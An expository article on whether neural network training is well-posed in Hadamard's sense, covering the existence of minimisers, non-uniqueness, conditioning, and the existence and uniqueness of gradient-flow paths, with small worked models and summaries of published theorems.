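# Well-posedness of neural network training: existence, uniqueness and continuous dependence on initial weights and data

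## What well-posedness means for training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers so that the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. Training the same network twice on the same examples can produce different numbers, and sometimes models that behave differently. Mathematicians call a problem well-posed when a solution exists, is unique, and changes continuously with the problem's inputs. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. Whether training is well-posed affects how much anyone can say about a trained model from its specification alone.

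There is no single verdict, because the word "training" covers several mathematical problems, and some of them pass conditions that others fail.

### Hadamard's three conditions

The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard introduced well-posedness in a 1902 paper on partial differential equations, which physicists use to describe heat, waves and fluids. According to Almasy (2009), in *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics*, the paper required only that a solution exist and be unique for arbitrary data. *Methodology of Syntheses of Knowledge*, which discusses how to formulate problems in mathematical physics, reports the same two conditions. The third, continuous dependence on the data, came later, although writers often credit all three to the 1902 paper. The historian of science Park (2026), in *Blindspots of empiricism in the discovery of chaos theory*, traces the growing weight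 that Hadamard gave to continuity, which he defended in lectures published in 1923. He argued on empirical grounds that nobody measures an initial state exactly, so a system whose outcome depended on unobservable differences "would appear to us as being governed by pure chance".

The entry *Ill-posed problems* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives the modern definition, which uses a space U of possible data and a space Z of possible solutions, each with its own measure of distance. The problem is well-posed on this pair of spaces if every u in U has exactly one solution z = R(u), and if for every tolerance ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that any two data points within δ of each other have solutions within ε of each other. The choice of pair matters because an equation that fails this test may pass it with a different measure of distance or a smaller set of data. The same choice arises with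 neural networks, since one can measure the distance between two models by comparing their weights or their outputs.

Heat flow gives an example of each kind. The temperature u(x, t) of a thin metal ring at position x and time t obeys the heat equation, in which the rate of change of u in time equals its second derivative in space. Predicting tomorrow's temperatures from today's is well-posed. Exactly one solution exists, and if two starting profiles differ by at most ε, the later profiles also differ by at most ε, because heat flow evens differences out.

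Recovering yesterday's temperatures from today's is ill-posed. *The well posed student* (Bellenot, 2014) shows why with one formula. The function ε·sin(nx)·exp(−n²t) solves the heat equation for every whole number n. At time 0 it is a ripple of height ε, which may be too small to measure. At time −1 its height was ε·exp(n²). With ε = 0.001, that is about 8 degrees for n = 3 and about 72 million for n = 5. However small the error in today's measurement, it can hide a fine ripple that was enormous at time −1. A solution also need not exist. No earlier temperatures could have produced a profile with a sharp corner, because heat flow would have rounded the corner off.

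Hadamard thought that problems with a physical meaning ought to be well-posed, and for a long time mathematicians treated ill-posed ones as curiosities. Almasy attributes that attitude to nineteenth-century physics. Many scientific problems are inverse problems, which infer causes from effects, such as imaging the lungs from electrical currents measured on the chest. These are typically ill-posed, and people solve them by regularisation, which adds information that the data do not contain, such as a preference for small or smooth solutions. Training resembles these inverse problems in that it turns a finite list of examples into a function defined on every possible input.

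### The parts of a training run

Lim, Michałek and Qi (2019), in *Best k-layer neural network approximations*, describe a network as alternating between two kinds of step. One multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a vector. The other applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to each number separately. The entries of all the matrices and vectors are the weights, collected in a single vector θ. A common activation function is ReLU, max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its graph has a corner at zero, so it has no derivative there.

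The training loss L(θ) measures the misfit between the network's outputs and the labels, which are the correct answers for the training examples. It is often half the sum of the squared errors. A minimiser is a setting of the weights θ at which L equals its infimum, the greatest lower bound of its values. Some practitioners add weight decay to the loss, a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² with λ a small positive number.

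Nobody finds good weights for a large network by solving equations. The usual method relies on the gradient ∇L(θ), the vector of the loss's rates of change with respect to each weight, which points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent moves the weights the opposite way, over and over:

θ(next) = θ − η∇L(θ),

where η is the step size. If one lets the steps become ever smaller and more numerous, the jagged sequence turns into a smooth curve that satisfies the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). This idealisation is gradient flow, and mathematicians like it because a century and more of theory about differential equations applies to it.

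Real runs also involve chance. The software draws the starting weights at random, and usually shuffles the examples and computes each step from a small batch of them. It generates these choices from one number, the seed, so reusing the seed reproduces them. The training procedure is everything that turns data into a trained model: the architecture, the loss, the starting weights, the order of the data, the step sizes, the stopping time and the hardware's arithmetic.

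### Two small models

Two models, each with two weights, are enough to exhibit most of the phenomena.

Model A takes an input with two components and returns w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its only training example is the input (1, 0) with label 1. The output on that example is w₁, so the loss is ½(w₁ − 1)², and every point on the line w₁ = 1 is a minimiser with zero loss. The gradient is (w₁ − 1, 0), so under gradient flow w₁ approaches 1 at an exponential rate while w₂ keeps its initial value. On the input (0, 1) the trained model returns w₂, so this prediction depends on the initial weights and not on the training data. A run that starts from (0, 0.3) ends with the prediction 0.3, and a run that starts from (0, −2) ends with −2.

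Model B, about the smallest possible two-layer network, takes a number x and returns u·v·x, where u and v are its weights. Its one training example is the input 1 with label 1, so the loss is ½(uv − 1)². The minimisers are all the pairs (u, v) with uv = 1. They form a hyperbola with two branches, which includes (1, 1), (2, ½) and (−1, −1). All these pairs define the same function, which returns x unchanged.

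In both models the loss has infinitely many minimisers. Model A's minimisers give different predictions on new inputs, while Model B's all give the same ones, so the number of minimisers alone is a poor guide to how uncertain the trained model's behaviour is.

In Model A, weight decay leaves exactly one minimiser, (1/(1 + λ), 0), and the prediction on (0, 1) becomes 0. This prediction comes from the penalty, because the data still do not constrain the second weight. In Model B, for λ below 1, weight decay leaves two minimisers, u = v = √(1 − λ) and u = v = −√(1 − λ). The weights are still not unique, but both minimisers give the same function.

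### Three problems called "training"

The minimiser problem is to find the best weights for given data. Lim and colleagues treat the existence and uniqueness of a minimiser as the first mathematical questions about this problem, and show that for common activation functions a minimiser may not exist. There can also be many minimisers, so the solution is in general a set of them, and continuity means that a small change in the data moves the whole set only a little. In *On the Stability Properties and the Optimization Landscape of Training Problems*, Christof (2020) takes the labels as the data and proves that, under broad conditions, the solution set can jump when the labels change slightly.

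The Encyclopedia of Mathematics distinguishes finding the lowest value of a quantity from finding where that value occurs. For squared error, finding the lowest loss is a well-posed problem even when finding the weights that achieve it is not. If the labels are listed as one vector, the square root of the lowest loss is, up to a constant factor, the distance from that vector to the set of all output vectors the network can produce on the training inputs. This distance always exists, is unique, and changes by at most δ if the labels move by δ.

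The path problem is to follow gradient flow from given starting weights. This is an initial-value problem, like predicting a planet's orbit from its current position and velocity, and it has the most favourable theory of the three. *Convergence and Recovery Guarantees of Unsupervised Neural Networks for Inverse Problems* (2023) applies the Cauchy–Lipschitz theorem to networks smooth enough that, within any bounded region, the gradient changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the weights. Exactly one path then leaves each starting point, and either it continues for all time or the weights grow without bound in finite time.

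The procedure problem is to go from the whole training procedure to a trained function. This version is closest to what engineers do. A solution usually exists, since a program that runs for a set number of steps will return something unless its numbers overflow. Uniqueness depends partly on how completely the procedure is described, and it holds if the description fixes every choice that affects the result. Most of the substantive questions are about continuity, meaning whether small changes in the initial weights or data lead to only small changes in the trained function.

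| Problem | Existence | Uniqueness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimiser problem: from data to best weights | Some weights attain the infimum of the loss | Only one setting of the weights attains it | A small change in the data moves the set of minimisers a little |
| Path problem: from starting weights to a path | Gradient flow has a solution for as long as training lasts | Only one path leaves each starting point | Nearby starting weights give paths that stay close over any fixed stretch of time |
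| Procedure problem: from the full procedure to a trained function | The run ends and returns a function | The description settles every choice that affects the result | A small change in data, starting weights or arithmetic changes the function a little |

Model A's minimiser problem is ill-posed, because a line of weights is optimal. Its path problem is well-posed and unusually well behaved, since two paths that start a distance δ apart never get further apart than that. The answer to the procedure problem depends on what the description specifies. If it specifies the starting weights (0, 0.3), the trained function is unique and its value at (0, 1) is 0.3. If it specifies only that both starting weights are drawn from the standard normal distribution, it does not determine the prediction at (0, 1), but it does determine the distribution of that prediction over many runs, which is standard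 normal. Someone who asserts that training "has no unique solution" and someone who replies that a training run "always gives the same answer" may therefore both be right about Model A.

### Four levels of agreement

Uniqueness also depends on when two solutions count as the same. Two trained models can match in their weights, their outputs on the training data, their outputs on all inputs, or their aggregate scores, such as the percentage of correct answers on a held-out test set.

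Two models with the same architecture and weights give the same output on every input. Two models that give the same output on every input also give the same outputs on the training data and the same value for every score computed from outputs. None of the converses holds. In Model B, the weights (1, 1) and (2, ½) give the same output on every input. In Model A, the weights (1, 0.3) and (1, −2) give the same output on the training example but different outputs on every input whose second component is not zero.

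Scores are the loosest level at which to compare models. If the true answer is x₁ and the second component is zero in every test input, all the minimisers of Model A get the same perfect score, and the test does not reveal that they disagree on other inputs. Models with equal but imperfect scores can disagree even on the test inputs. For example, two classifiers that each get 90 out of 100 test questions right may make their ten mistakes on different questions, and so differ in correctness on as many as 20. Researchers use the term underspecification when a training procedure can return many models with equally good held-out scores but different behaviour elsewhere.

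Christof's analysis shows that for some labels that no setting of the weights fits exactly, the best attainable outputs on the training data are not unique. Geometrically, the labels are like a point midway between two branches of a curve, which has two nearest points on the curve. Those two points are different sets of answers to the training examples, so relabelling equivalent weights cannot turn one into the other. Non-uniqueness in neural networks therefore can't always be explained as the harmless kind in Model B, where many descriptions give the same function.

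The choice of level likewise affects continuity, because it determines which distance is used. In Model B, the weights (1, 1) and (1000, 0.001) are almost a thousand units apart but define the same function. A change in the data that moved a run from one pair to the other would change the weights greatly without affecting the model's outputs.

### Well-conditioned, deterministic, predictable

Continuity guarantees only that small enough changes in the data have small effects. Conditioning measures how small those changes must be. Suppose Model A gets a second training example, with input (1, 0.001) and label 1. The only exact fit is now (1, 0), and the solution depends continuously on the labels, so the problem is well-posed for this pair of inputs. But raising the second label by one per cent, from 1 to 1.01, changes the exact fit to (1, 10).

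For a system of linear equations Ax = b, such as this one, the condition number κ(A) = ‖A‖·‖A⁻¹‖ bounds the factor by which a relative error in b can grow in x. Here it is about 2,000. *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences* (2026) describes a system with a very large condition number as practically ill-posed even when it passes all of Hadamard's tests, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics goes further and lists ill-conditioned linear systems among the ill-posed problems. The stricter usage of Lim and colleagues, in which an ill-conditioned problem is a well-posed one that lies near an ill-posed one, seems preferable. The example is such a problem, because if 0.001 is reduced to zero, the two training inputs coincide, and there are infinitely many exact fits if the labels agree and none if they differ. Under either usage, label errors of one per cent can still produce much larger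 errors in the fitted weights.

A training procedure is deterministic if the same inputs always lead to the same result. With a fixed seed, and hardware that performs its arithmetic in the same order each time, a training run has exactly one outcome, but that outcome can still jump when the starting weights or data change slightly. Consider a model that returns max(w, 0)·x, with one weight and a ReLU, trained on the input 1 with label 1 by gradient descent with step size 1. From w = 0.001, the slope of the loss is −0.999, so the first step takes the weight to 1 and the model fits its example exactly. From w = −0.001, the ReLU outputs zero and the slope is zero, so the weight never moves and the model returns 0 for the input 1 however long the run lasts. Both runs are exactly repeatable, although a difference of 0.002 in the starting weight determines whether the model learns its example.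 Repeating a run therefore tests determinism, but doesn't show what would happen from a slightly different starting weight.

Predictability depends on what an observer knows and can compute. Park points out that chaotic systems of ordinary differential equations depend continuously on their starting points and so satisfy Hadamard's third condition, but tiny errors grow so fast that long-range forecasts fail. The physicist Pierre Duhem, whose 1906 book Park discusses, proposed a better test of predictability than continuity. He considered a calculation useful to a physicist only if all the starting states compatible with the measurements lead to roughly the same result.

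Training is easier to predict than astronomy in one respect, because an engineer can know the starting weights exactly and run the procedure. But the engineer usually has no forecast that takes less computation than the run itself, or that would still hold for a slightly different dataset, seed or machine. An ill-posed problem can also have perfectly predictable parts. The training data don't determine the second weight of Model A, but all of its minimisers return 3 on the input (3, 0).

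## Whether a best set of weights exists

The usual training losses are never negative, so each has an infimum. Hadamard's first condition also requires that some setting of the weights attains it. A continuous function attains its infimum on a closed and bounded region, but the space of weights is unbounded, so a loss can keep falling towards its infimum as the weights move outwards without ever reaching it.

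### A loss that never stops falling

Suppose a classifier has a single weight w and outputs w on its only training example, where any positive output is correct. A standard loss for this task is log(1 + e^(−w)), the two-class case of the cross-entropy loss used to train classifiers and language models. This loss is positive for every w and tends to zero as w grows, so its infimum is zero and no weight attains it.

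Gradient flow on this loss obeys dw/dt = 1/(1 + e^w). From w = 0, the solution satisfies w + e^w = t + 1. Once e^w is much larger than w, this gives w ≈ log t and a loss of about 1/t. At time 100 the weight is about 4.57 and the loss about 0.010, and at time 10,000 they are about 9.21 and 0.0001. The weight grows without bound, but a hundredfold increase in time adds only about 4.6 to it.

Conflicting labels can restore a minimiser. Suppose the training set has 100 copies of the same input, 99 with a positive label and one with a negative label. A large w now gives a high loss on the negative copy, and the total loss has its minimum at w = log 99, or about 4.6. If some setting of a network's weights classifies every training example correctly, there are no such conflicts, and scaling up the final layer pushes the loss towards zero without ever reaching it. Le, Riccietti and Gribonval (2023),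 in *Does a sparse ReLU network training problem always admit an optimum?*, point out that this happens with a single training example, whatever the architecture, and leave open how much a large and varied training set helps.

Weights that grow without bound can still converge in direction, meaning that w/‖w‖ has a limit. For a linear classifier, which predicts a class from the sign of w·x, the direction determines every prediction and the length affects only the confidence. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2018), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, considered data that some hyperplane separates without error. They proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss, with small enough steps, converges in direction to the hyperplane with the largest margin, which is the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest training example. The limit doesn't depend on the starting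 weights. The error in the direction shrinks very slowly, like 1/log t after t steps.

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2020) covers networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c, such as ReLU networks without bias terms. Once the loss is low enough that every training example is classified correctly, a smoothed and normalised version of the margin never decreases under gradient flow. Any direction that the weights approach satisfies the first-order conditions for a largest margin, but these conditions don't guarantee that the margin is the largest possible. The guarantee for deeper networks is therefore weaker than for linear classifiers, where training can lead to a definite set of answers even though no best weights exist.

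### Neurons that merge

Squared error penalises outputs that are too large as well as those that are too small, so scaling up the final layer doesn't help indefinitely. The weights can still escape to infinity by another route. Give two hidden neurons almost the same added constant, and combine them with large output weights of opposite sign:

n[σ(x + 1/n) − σ(x)],

where σ is the activation function. As n grows, the two neurons merge, their output weights n and −n grow without bound, and the combination tends to the derivative σ′(x). Martinet and Bungert (2026), in *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks*, trace a series of earlier non-existence results to this collapse. For a smooth activation function, no network of the same size generally equals the derivative.

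For ReLU, the formula gives a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 between x = −1/n and x = 0. Its limit is a step, which no ReLU network can equal because ReLU networks are continuous. If the target is this step and the loss is the squared error integrated over an interval around zero, the ramp has a loss of 1/(3n), so the infimum is zero, but no weights attain it. Gallon, Jentzen and Lindner (2022), in *Blow up phenomena for gradient descent optimization methods*, proved this for networks with one input, one output and one hidden layer of at least two neurons. The argument needs inputs that fill the whole interval. With finitely many training inputs, the ramp can rise entirely between two neighbouring inputs, and the network then matches every label exactly.

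Smooth activation functions fail on much tamer targets. Gallon and colleagues show that for the target x² on an interval, no minimiser exists with the logistic, tanh, softplus or several other smooth activation functions, again for any width from two upwards. Two neurons suffice to approach the target. If b is a point where the second derivative σ″(b) is not zero, then

(n²/σ″(b)) · [σ(b + x/n) + σ(b − x/n) − 2σ(b)]

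tends to x² as n grows, while the output weights grow like n². With ReLU, by contrast, a minimiser exists for every target on the interval whose slope is bounded. Among the activation functions they compare in this setting, which include powers of ReLU, only ReLU itself has this property.

### Six examples without a best fit

Non-existence can also occur with a handful of training examples. Lim and colleagues constructed a case for a ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, which has twelve weights. For each whole number k, one setting of the weights gives the hidden values

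h₁ = max(−x₁ + (2k + 1)x₂, 0) and h₂ = max(x₁ + (k − 1)x₂, 0),

and the outputs (h₁ − 2h₂, h₂/k). On the six training examples it returns the following.

| Input | Label | Network output |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−2, 1/k) |
| (2, 0) | (−4, 0) | (−4, 2/k) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The sum of squared errors is 5/k², which tends to zero as k grows, so the infimum is zero. The weight on h₂ must be small, here 1/k, to keep the second output near zero on the first five inputs, so h₂ must be large, here k, for that output to reach 1 on the sixth.

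An exact fit is impossible. The labels (2, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1) don't lie on one line, so the final layer, which maps a plane to a plane, must be invertible. The first five labels lie on a line, and going down the table the gaps between them have lengths 1, 1, 2 and 2. Inverting the final layer shows that the hidden values (h₁, h₂) must change by some fixed amount u at each of the first two steps and by 2u at each of the last two. But as the input moves along a line, a single ReLU neuron has slope zero on one side of its corner and one fixed slope on the other, so it can't change steadily at one non-zero rate and then at twice that rate. So u must be zero, which would make all five outputs equal.

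With a third hidden neuron, a minimiser exists. If the hidden values are max(−x₁, 0), max(x₁, 0) and h₃ = max(x₂, 0), the outputs (max(−x₁, 0) − 2max(x₁, 0) + 2h₃, h₃) match all six labels. This is typical of overparameterised networks with squared error. If some weights fit the labels exactly, their loss is zero, so they are minimisers.

Lim and colleagues could not determine whether ReLU networks lack a minimiser for more than exceptional sets of labels. They proved that tanh networks can lack one with positive probability. Their example has one hidden neuron, inputs 0, 1 and 2, and labels 0, 2 and 1. The network d + c·tanh(ax + b) is always rising, always falling or constant, so it can't rise and then fall as the labels do. Its closest fit would have outputs 0, 1.5 and 1.5, with a sum of squared errors of 0.5. The network can approach this fit as the tanh becomes steeper between the first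 two inputs, but it can't reach it, because a non-constant tanh never gives equal outputs at two different inputs. The same argument holds after small changes to the three labels, so a whole region of label triples has no minimiser. The example also works for the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is a shifted and rescaled tanh.

A ReLU neuron's output can be exactly constant over part of its input range, and 1.5 − 1.5·max(1 − x, 0) returns 0, 1.5 and 1.5 on these inputs. The loss on these three examples therefore has a minimiser with ReLU but not with tanh.

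### Guarantees for one hidden layer and one output

Le and colleagues proved that a best set of weights exists for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a single output, on any finite training set. The loss on each example must be continuous, grow without bound as the prediction moves away from the label, and be lowest when the two are equal. Squared error meets these conditions, but cross-entropy does not. The result also covers sparse networks, in which a fixed set of weights is held at zero.

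Dereich and Kassing (2023) proved in *On the existence of optimal shallow feedforward networks with ReLU activation* that a best set of weights exists when the inputs fill a region instead of forming a finite list. They assume that the inputs have a continuous probability density on a closed and bounded set, and that every hyperplane through the interior of the set's convex hull (the smallest convex region containing the set) passes through a point where the density is positive. A set in two pieces fails this second condition if a hyperplane fits in the gap between them. The loss must vary continuously with the input, and as a function of the prediction it must be strictly convex and have a minimum. Squared error with a continuous target meets these requirements on the loss.

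To deal directly with merging neurons, they first enlarge the family of networks to include functions with jumps, and prove that the enlarged family has a best member. They then show that a function with a jump can't do better than every network. Replacing the jump with a steep ramp makes the predictions pass through the values between the two sides. Because the loss is strictly convex, its average over those values is below the average of its values at the two ends, so a suitable ramp reduces the loss. This argument doesn't apply to the step target in the work of Gallon and colleagues, because that target is discontinuous.

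Neither guarantee covers the six-point example, which has two outputs. Two hidden neurons can fit either output exactly on its own, but not both at once. The function max(−x₁, 0) − 2max(x₁ − x₂, 0) matches the first column of labels, and max(x₂, 0) matches the second.

The choice of inputs matters too. Le and colleagues also show that if networks with one hidden layer, any number of outputs and no forced zeros converge uniformly on a cube, their limit is a network of the same size. The six-point networks approach labels that no such network fits, so they can't converge uniformly on a square containing the six inputs. For large k, their first output approaches −3x₁ + 3x₂ above the line x₂ = 0 and zero below it, so the limit has a jump at this line, which contains five of the six training inputs.

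Sparse networks with several outputs can fail in a way that one can detect without any training data. Le and colleagues replace the ReLU with the identity function and drop the added constants, so that the network multiplies its input by a product of matrices with the prescribed zeros. If a sequence of such products can converge to a matrix that isn't itself such a product, then some finite training set leaves the ReLU network without a minimiser. Suppose the second-layer matrix must be zero above its diagonal and the first-layer matrix zero below it. In the two-by-two case, writing the rows of each matrix in order,

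[ε, 1; 1, 0] = [1, 0; 1/ε, 1] · [ε, 1; 0, −1/ε].

As ε tends to zero, the left side tends to [0, 1; 1, 0], which has no factorisation of this form, and two entries on the right grow without bound.

An exact algorithm can decide in principle whether a sparsity pattern has this defect, but its running time is doubly exponential, and the software that Le and colleagues tried handled triangular matrices of size two but did not finish at size three. A faster check for one hidden layer looks for fragments of the triangular pattern. It can miss defects, but every defect it reports is real. When Le and colleagues applied it to random patterns for pairs of 100-by-100 matrices, it flagged most of the patterns in which each matrix kept at most a fifth of its entries. Pruning, which removes weights to reduce the computation a network needs, can therefore create an existence problem that the full network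 did not have.

### Two hidden layers

The results so far depend on whether a family of networks is closed. A set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. The set of positive numbers isn't closed, because the sequence 1, ½, ⅓ and so on converges to zero, which is not positive. For the same reason, the set has no smallest member.

For functions, convergence depends on how one measures distance. The uniform norm uses the largest gap between two functions' values. Sobolev norms also count the gap between their slopes. In the Sobolev space called W^(1,p), the distance between u and v is

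(∫|u − v|^p + ∫|∇u − ∇v|^p)^(1/p).

Weak convergence requires only that weighted averages of the values and slopes converge, for every suitable fixed weighting. The functions sin(nx)/n converge weakly to zero, although their slopes, cos(nx), keep oscillating between −1 and 1. A weakly closed set contains the limit of every weakly convergent sequence of its members, so weak closedness is a stronger property than ordinary closedness. Weak closedness is useful because every bounded sequence in W^(1,p) has a weakly convergent subsequence when 1 < p < ∞.

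Martinet and Bungert proved that ReLU networks with one hidden layer of at most N neurons and one output form a weakly closed set in these Sobolev spaces, on any bounded, connected open region. When a group of neurons merges, its limit either has a jump or is a single ReLU neuron. A function with a jump lies outside the Sobolev space because its derivative is not an ordinary function, so the limit must be a single neuron. The region must be connected because otherwise the jump could fall in a gap between two pieces of the region, and the limit could still lie in the Sobolev space.

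It follows that for p above 1 a minimiser exists for every objective that grows without bound as the Sobolev norm grows and whose value at a weak limit is no greater than any limit of its values along the sequence. These objectives include the energies of the Deep Ritz method, which solves differential equations by minimising an energy over networks, and Sobolev training, which fits a target's slopes as well as its values. At p = 1 existence can fail. A ramp of slope n and width 1/n contributes n^(p−1) to the integral of |slope|^p. This contribution grows without bound with n when p is above 1, but stays at 1 when p = 1, so the objective no longer rules out sequences that approach a jump.

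The set of functions that a ReLU network can represent need not be closed in the uniform norm when the network has two hidden layers. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Topological Properties of the Set of Functions Generated by Neural Networks of Fixed Size*, proved that the set is closed for networks with one hidden layer, and for deeper networks if the weights stay within a fixed bound. They conjectured that the bound was unnecessary. Martinet and Bungert disproved the conjecture with networks that have at least two inputs, four neurons in the first hidden layer and six in the second. The AI model Claude first derived the counterexample, and Martinet and Bungert then refined and verified it.

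The construction gives the input coordinate x₂ a small coefficient in each first-layer neuron. Two of these neurons are max(x₁ − 1 + 2ηx₂, 0) and max(x₁ − 2 + ηx₂, 0), where η is a small positive number. Where both are active, the first minus the second, minus 1, equals ηx₂, which the second layer divides by η to recover x₂. The other two neurons do the same on the opposite side of the region. As η approaches 0, the four neurons come to depend on x₁ alone, but the second layer still recovers x₂ through weights of order 1/η. The networks converge to a function f that depends on x₂ and has four folds, at x₁ = 1, 2, 3 and 4. A network with five neurons in its first layer represents f exactly.

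To prove that four first-layer neurons aren't enough, Martinet and Bungert find twelve places where the creases of f meet in a way that a network with one hidden layer can't reproduce. Each of these places must lie on the fold of some first-layer neuron. A fold can pass through three of them only if it is one of four lines along which x₁ is constant, and any other fold passes through at most two. Four neurons can therefore cover all twelve places only if their folds are those four lines. But then the network would not depend on x₂, whereas f does.

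When the smaller network is fitted to the values and slopes of f, the infimum of the error is therefore zero, and no weights attain it. The same holds for squared error integrated over the region, because zero error would again require the network to equal f. In November 2026, Martinet and Bungert expected closedness to fail with three or more hidden layers as well, but left this open, along with whether it holds for two hidden layers and a single input. Their counterexample concerns a whole region of inputs, so it does not settle whether best weights exist for finitely many training examples.

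The theorems compare as follows.

| Source | Network | Loss | Inputs | Minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | ReLU, one hidden layer of two neurons, two outputs | Squared error | Six points | None for the labels given |
| Lim and colleagues | Tanh or sigmoid, one hidden neuron, one output | Squared error | Three points | None for a region of labels |
| Gallon and colleagues | One hidden layer of at least two neurons, one output | Integrated squared error | An interval | None for a step (ReLU) or x² (smooth activations) |
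| Le and colleagues | ReLU, one hidden layer, one output, any sparsity pattern | Continuous, unbounded, lowest at the label | Any finite set | Always |
| Dereich and Kassing | ReLU, one hidden layer, one output | Continuous in the input, strictly convex in the prediction, with a minimum | Continuous density on a bounded region | Always |
| Martinet and Bungert | ReLU, one hidden layer, one output | Controls values and slopes, p above 1 | Bounded, connected open region | Always |
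| Martinet and Bungert | ReLU, hidden layers of four and six neurons, one output | Error in values and slopes | Bounded open region, two or more dimensions | None for the target f |

### Diverging weights and weight decay

If a continuous loss has no minimiser, the weights must go to infinity along any run whose loss approaches the infimum. Gallon and colleagues give a short proof. If the weights returned infinitely often to some bounded region, a subsequence would converge to a point θ*. By continuity, the loss at θ* would equal the infimum, so θ* would be a minimiser, which contradicts the assumption. The argument applies to every training algorithm because it uses only the sequence of weights.

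It doesn't cover a run that stalls at a higher loss. For the step target and ReLU, however, Gallon and colleagues prove that at every width of at least two, there is a loss threshold above the infimum such that every gradient-flow path starting below it diverges. A path that did not diverge would converge to a stationary point, where the gradient vanishes, and all stationary points have a loss above the threshold. Since the loss never rises along gradient flow, a path that starts below the threshold can't reach one.

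Weight decay restores existence for any continuous loss L with a lower bound m. With the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² added, the total loss at θ = 0 is L(0), and it is greater than L(0) wherever ‖θ‖² exceeds 2(L(0) − m)/λ. Any minimiser must therefore lie in the ball where ‖θ‖² is at most 2(L(0) − m)/λ. This ball is closed and bounded, so the total loss, being continuous, attains a minimum on it. The argument holds for networks of any depth and for cross-entropy. The minimiser need not be unique, as Model B showed.

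How the minimiser behaves as the penalty shrinks depends on the original loss. With the loss log(1 + e^(−w)), the minimiser is about 3.36 for λ = 0.01 and 7.23 for λ = 0.0001, and it grows without bound as λ tends to zero. Martinet and Bungert show that the penalised minimisers stay bounded in their setting of one hidden layer, where the original loss has a minimiser. Let θ† be one with the smallest norm. A penalised minimiser can't have a larger norm than θ†, because θ† would then have a smaller penalty and a loss at least as low. It follows that any sequence of penalised minimisers with λ tending to zero has a subsequence that converges to a smallest-norm minimiser of the original loss.

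### Whether a low loss is enough

Training doesn't need a minimiser when only the loss matters, since some weights always come as close to the infimum as one likes. Training stops after finitely many steps anyway, and a loss of 0.0001 is as good as zero for most purposes. Insisting on a minimiser can even lead to a higher loss. Le and colleagues trained a network with the triangular sparsity pattern on 100,000 examples of a linear function that the network can approximate arbitrarily closely but not represent exactly. Weight decay kept the weights from diverging, but the runs without it reached a lower training loss.

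The effect of diverging weights on the trained function differs between the examples. In the one-weight classifier, stopping later changes the model's confidence but not its answer. The model assigns the correct class a probability of about 99 per cent at time 100 and 99.99 per cent at time 10,000. In Martinet and Bungert's two-layer counterexample, the weights diverge, but the slopes of the networks stay bounded and the functions converge uniformly to f. Stopping early would still give a usable approximation, although its large weights might cause numerical trouble.

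The six-point example is worse. At k = 1,000 the sum of squared errors is 0.000005, and the first output at the training input (1, 0) is −2, which is correct. But it is about −3 at (1, 0.001) and about 0 at (1, −0.001). Every network of this size with sufficiently low loss on these data has steep slopes, which the loss does not measure. If the loss could approach zero while the slopes stayed bounded, a subsequence of the networks would converge uniformly on a square containing the six inputs. By the closedness result of Le and colleagues, the limit would be a network of the same size that fits all six labels, and no such network exists.

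## Whether the path of training exists and is unique

Gradient descent computes the next weights from the current ones. If the software assigns a value to every derivative, including that of ReLU at zero, each step has exactly one result, so existence and uniqueness are trivial. They need proof for gradient flow, the limit in which the steps shrink to zero. If gradient flow has exactly one path from a given start, gradient descent approaches that path over any fixed stretch of time as the steps shrink. If there are several paths, runs that differ only in a minor detail can approach different ones.

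### Smooth activation functions

The Picard–Lindelöf theorem, another name for the Cauchy–Lipschitz theorem, guarantees exactly one path from each starting point for as long as the weights stay bounded. It requires the right-hand side of dθ/dt = F(θ) to be locally Lipschitz, meaning that every bounded region has a number K such that

‖F(θ) − F(θ′)‖ ≤ K‖θ − θ′‖

for all θ and θ′ in the region.

The proof builds the solution by repeated substitution. A solution satisfies θ(t) = θ(0) + ∫F(θ(τ))dτ, with the integral taken from 0 to t. Substituting a guess for the whole path into the right-hand side gives the next guess. Over a time shorter than 1/K, each substitution shrinks the gap between any two guesses by at least a fixed factor, so all guesses converge to the same path. For example, the first weight of Model A obeys dw₁/dt = 1 − w₁. If it starts from 0 and the first guess is w₁ = 0, substitution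 gives t, then t − t²/2, then t − t²/2 + t³/6. These are the first terms of the series for the exact solution, 1 − e^(−t).

The condition excludes equations such as dy/dt = 3y^(2/3), whose right-hand side is infinitely steep at zero. Starting from y(0) = 0, one solution stays at zero and another is y = t³. Others stay at zero until an arbitrary time T and then follow (t − T)³.

For gradient flow, F is −∇L. A network's output is built from sums, products and activation functions, so the training loss has continuous second derivatives if the activation function and the loss on each example do. These second derivatives are bounded on every bounded region, and this bound can serve as K. The argument applies to tanh, the sigmoid and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU.

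The theorem alone doesn't exclude weights that become infinite in finite time. The equation dy/dt = y² is locally Lipschitz, but from y = 1 its solution 1/(1 − t) ends at time 1. This is gradient flow on −y³/3, a function with no lower bound. A training loss can't fall below zero, and this rules out such a blow-up. Along gradient flow the loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², which is also the squared speed ‖dθ/dt‖². The integral of the squared speed is therefore at most the initial loss, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a bound on the distance covered by time T:

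‖θ(T) − θ(0)‖ ≤ √(T·L(θ(0))).

For the one-weight classifier with loss log(1 + e^(−w)), trained from w = 0, the bound at time 100 is about 8.3, and the actual weight is about 4.57.

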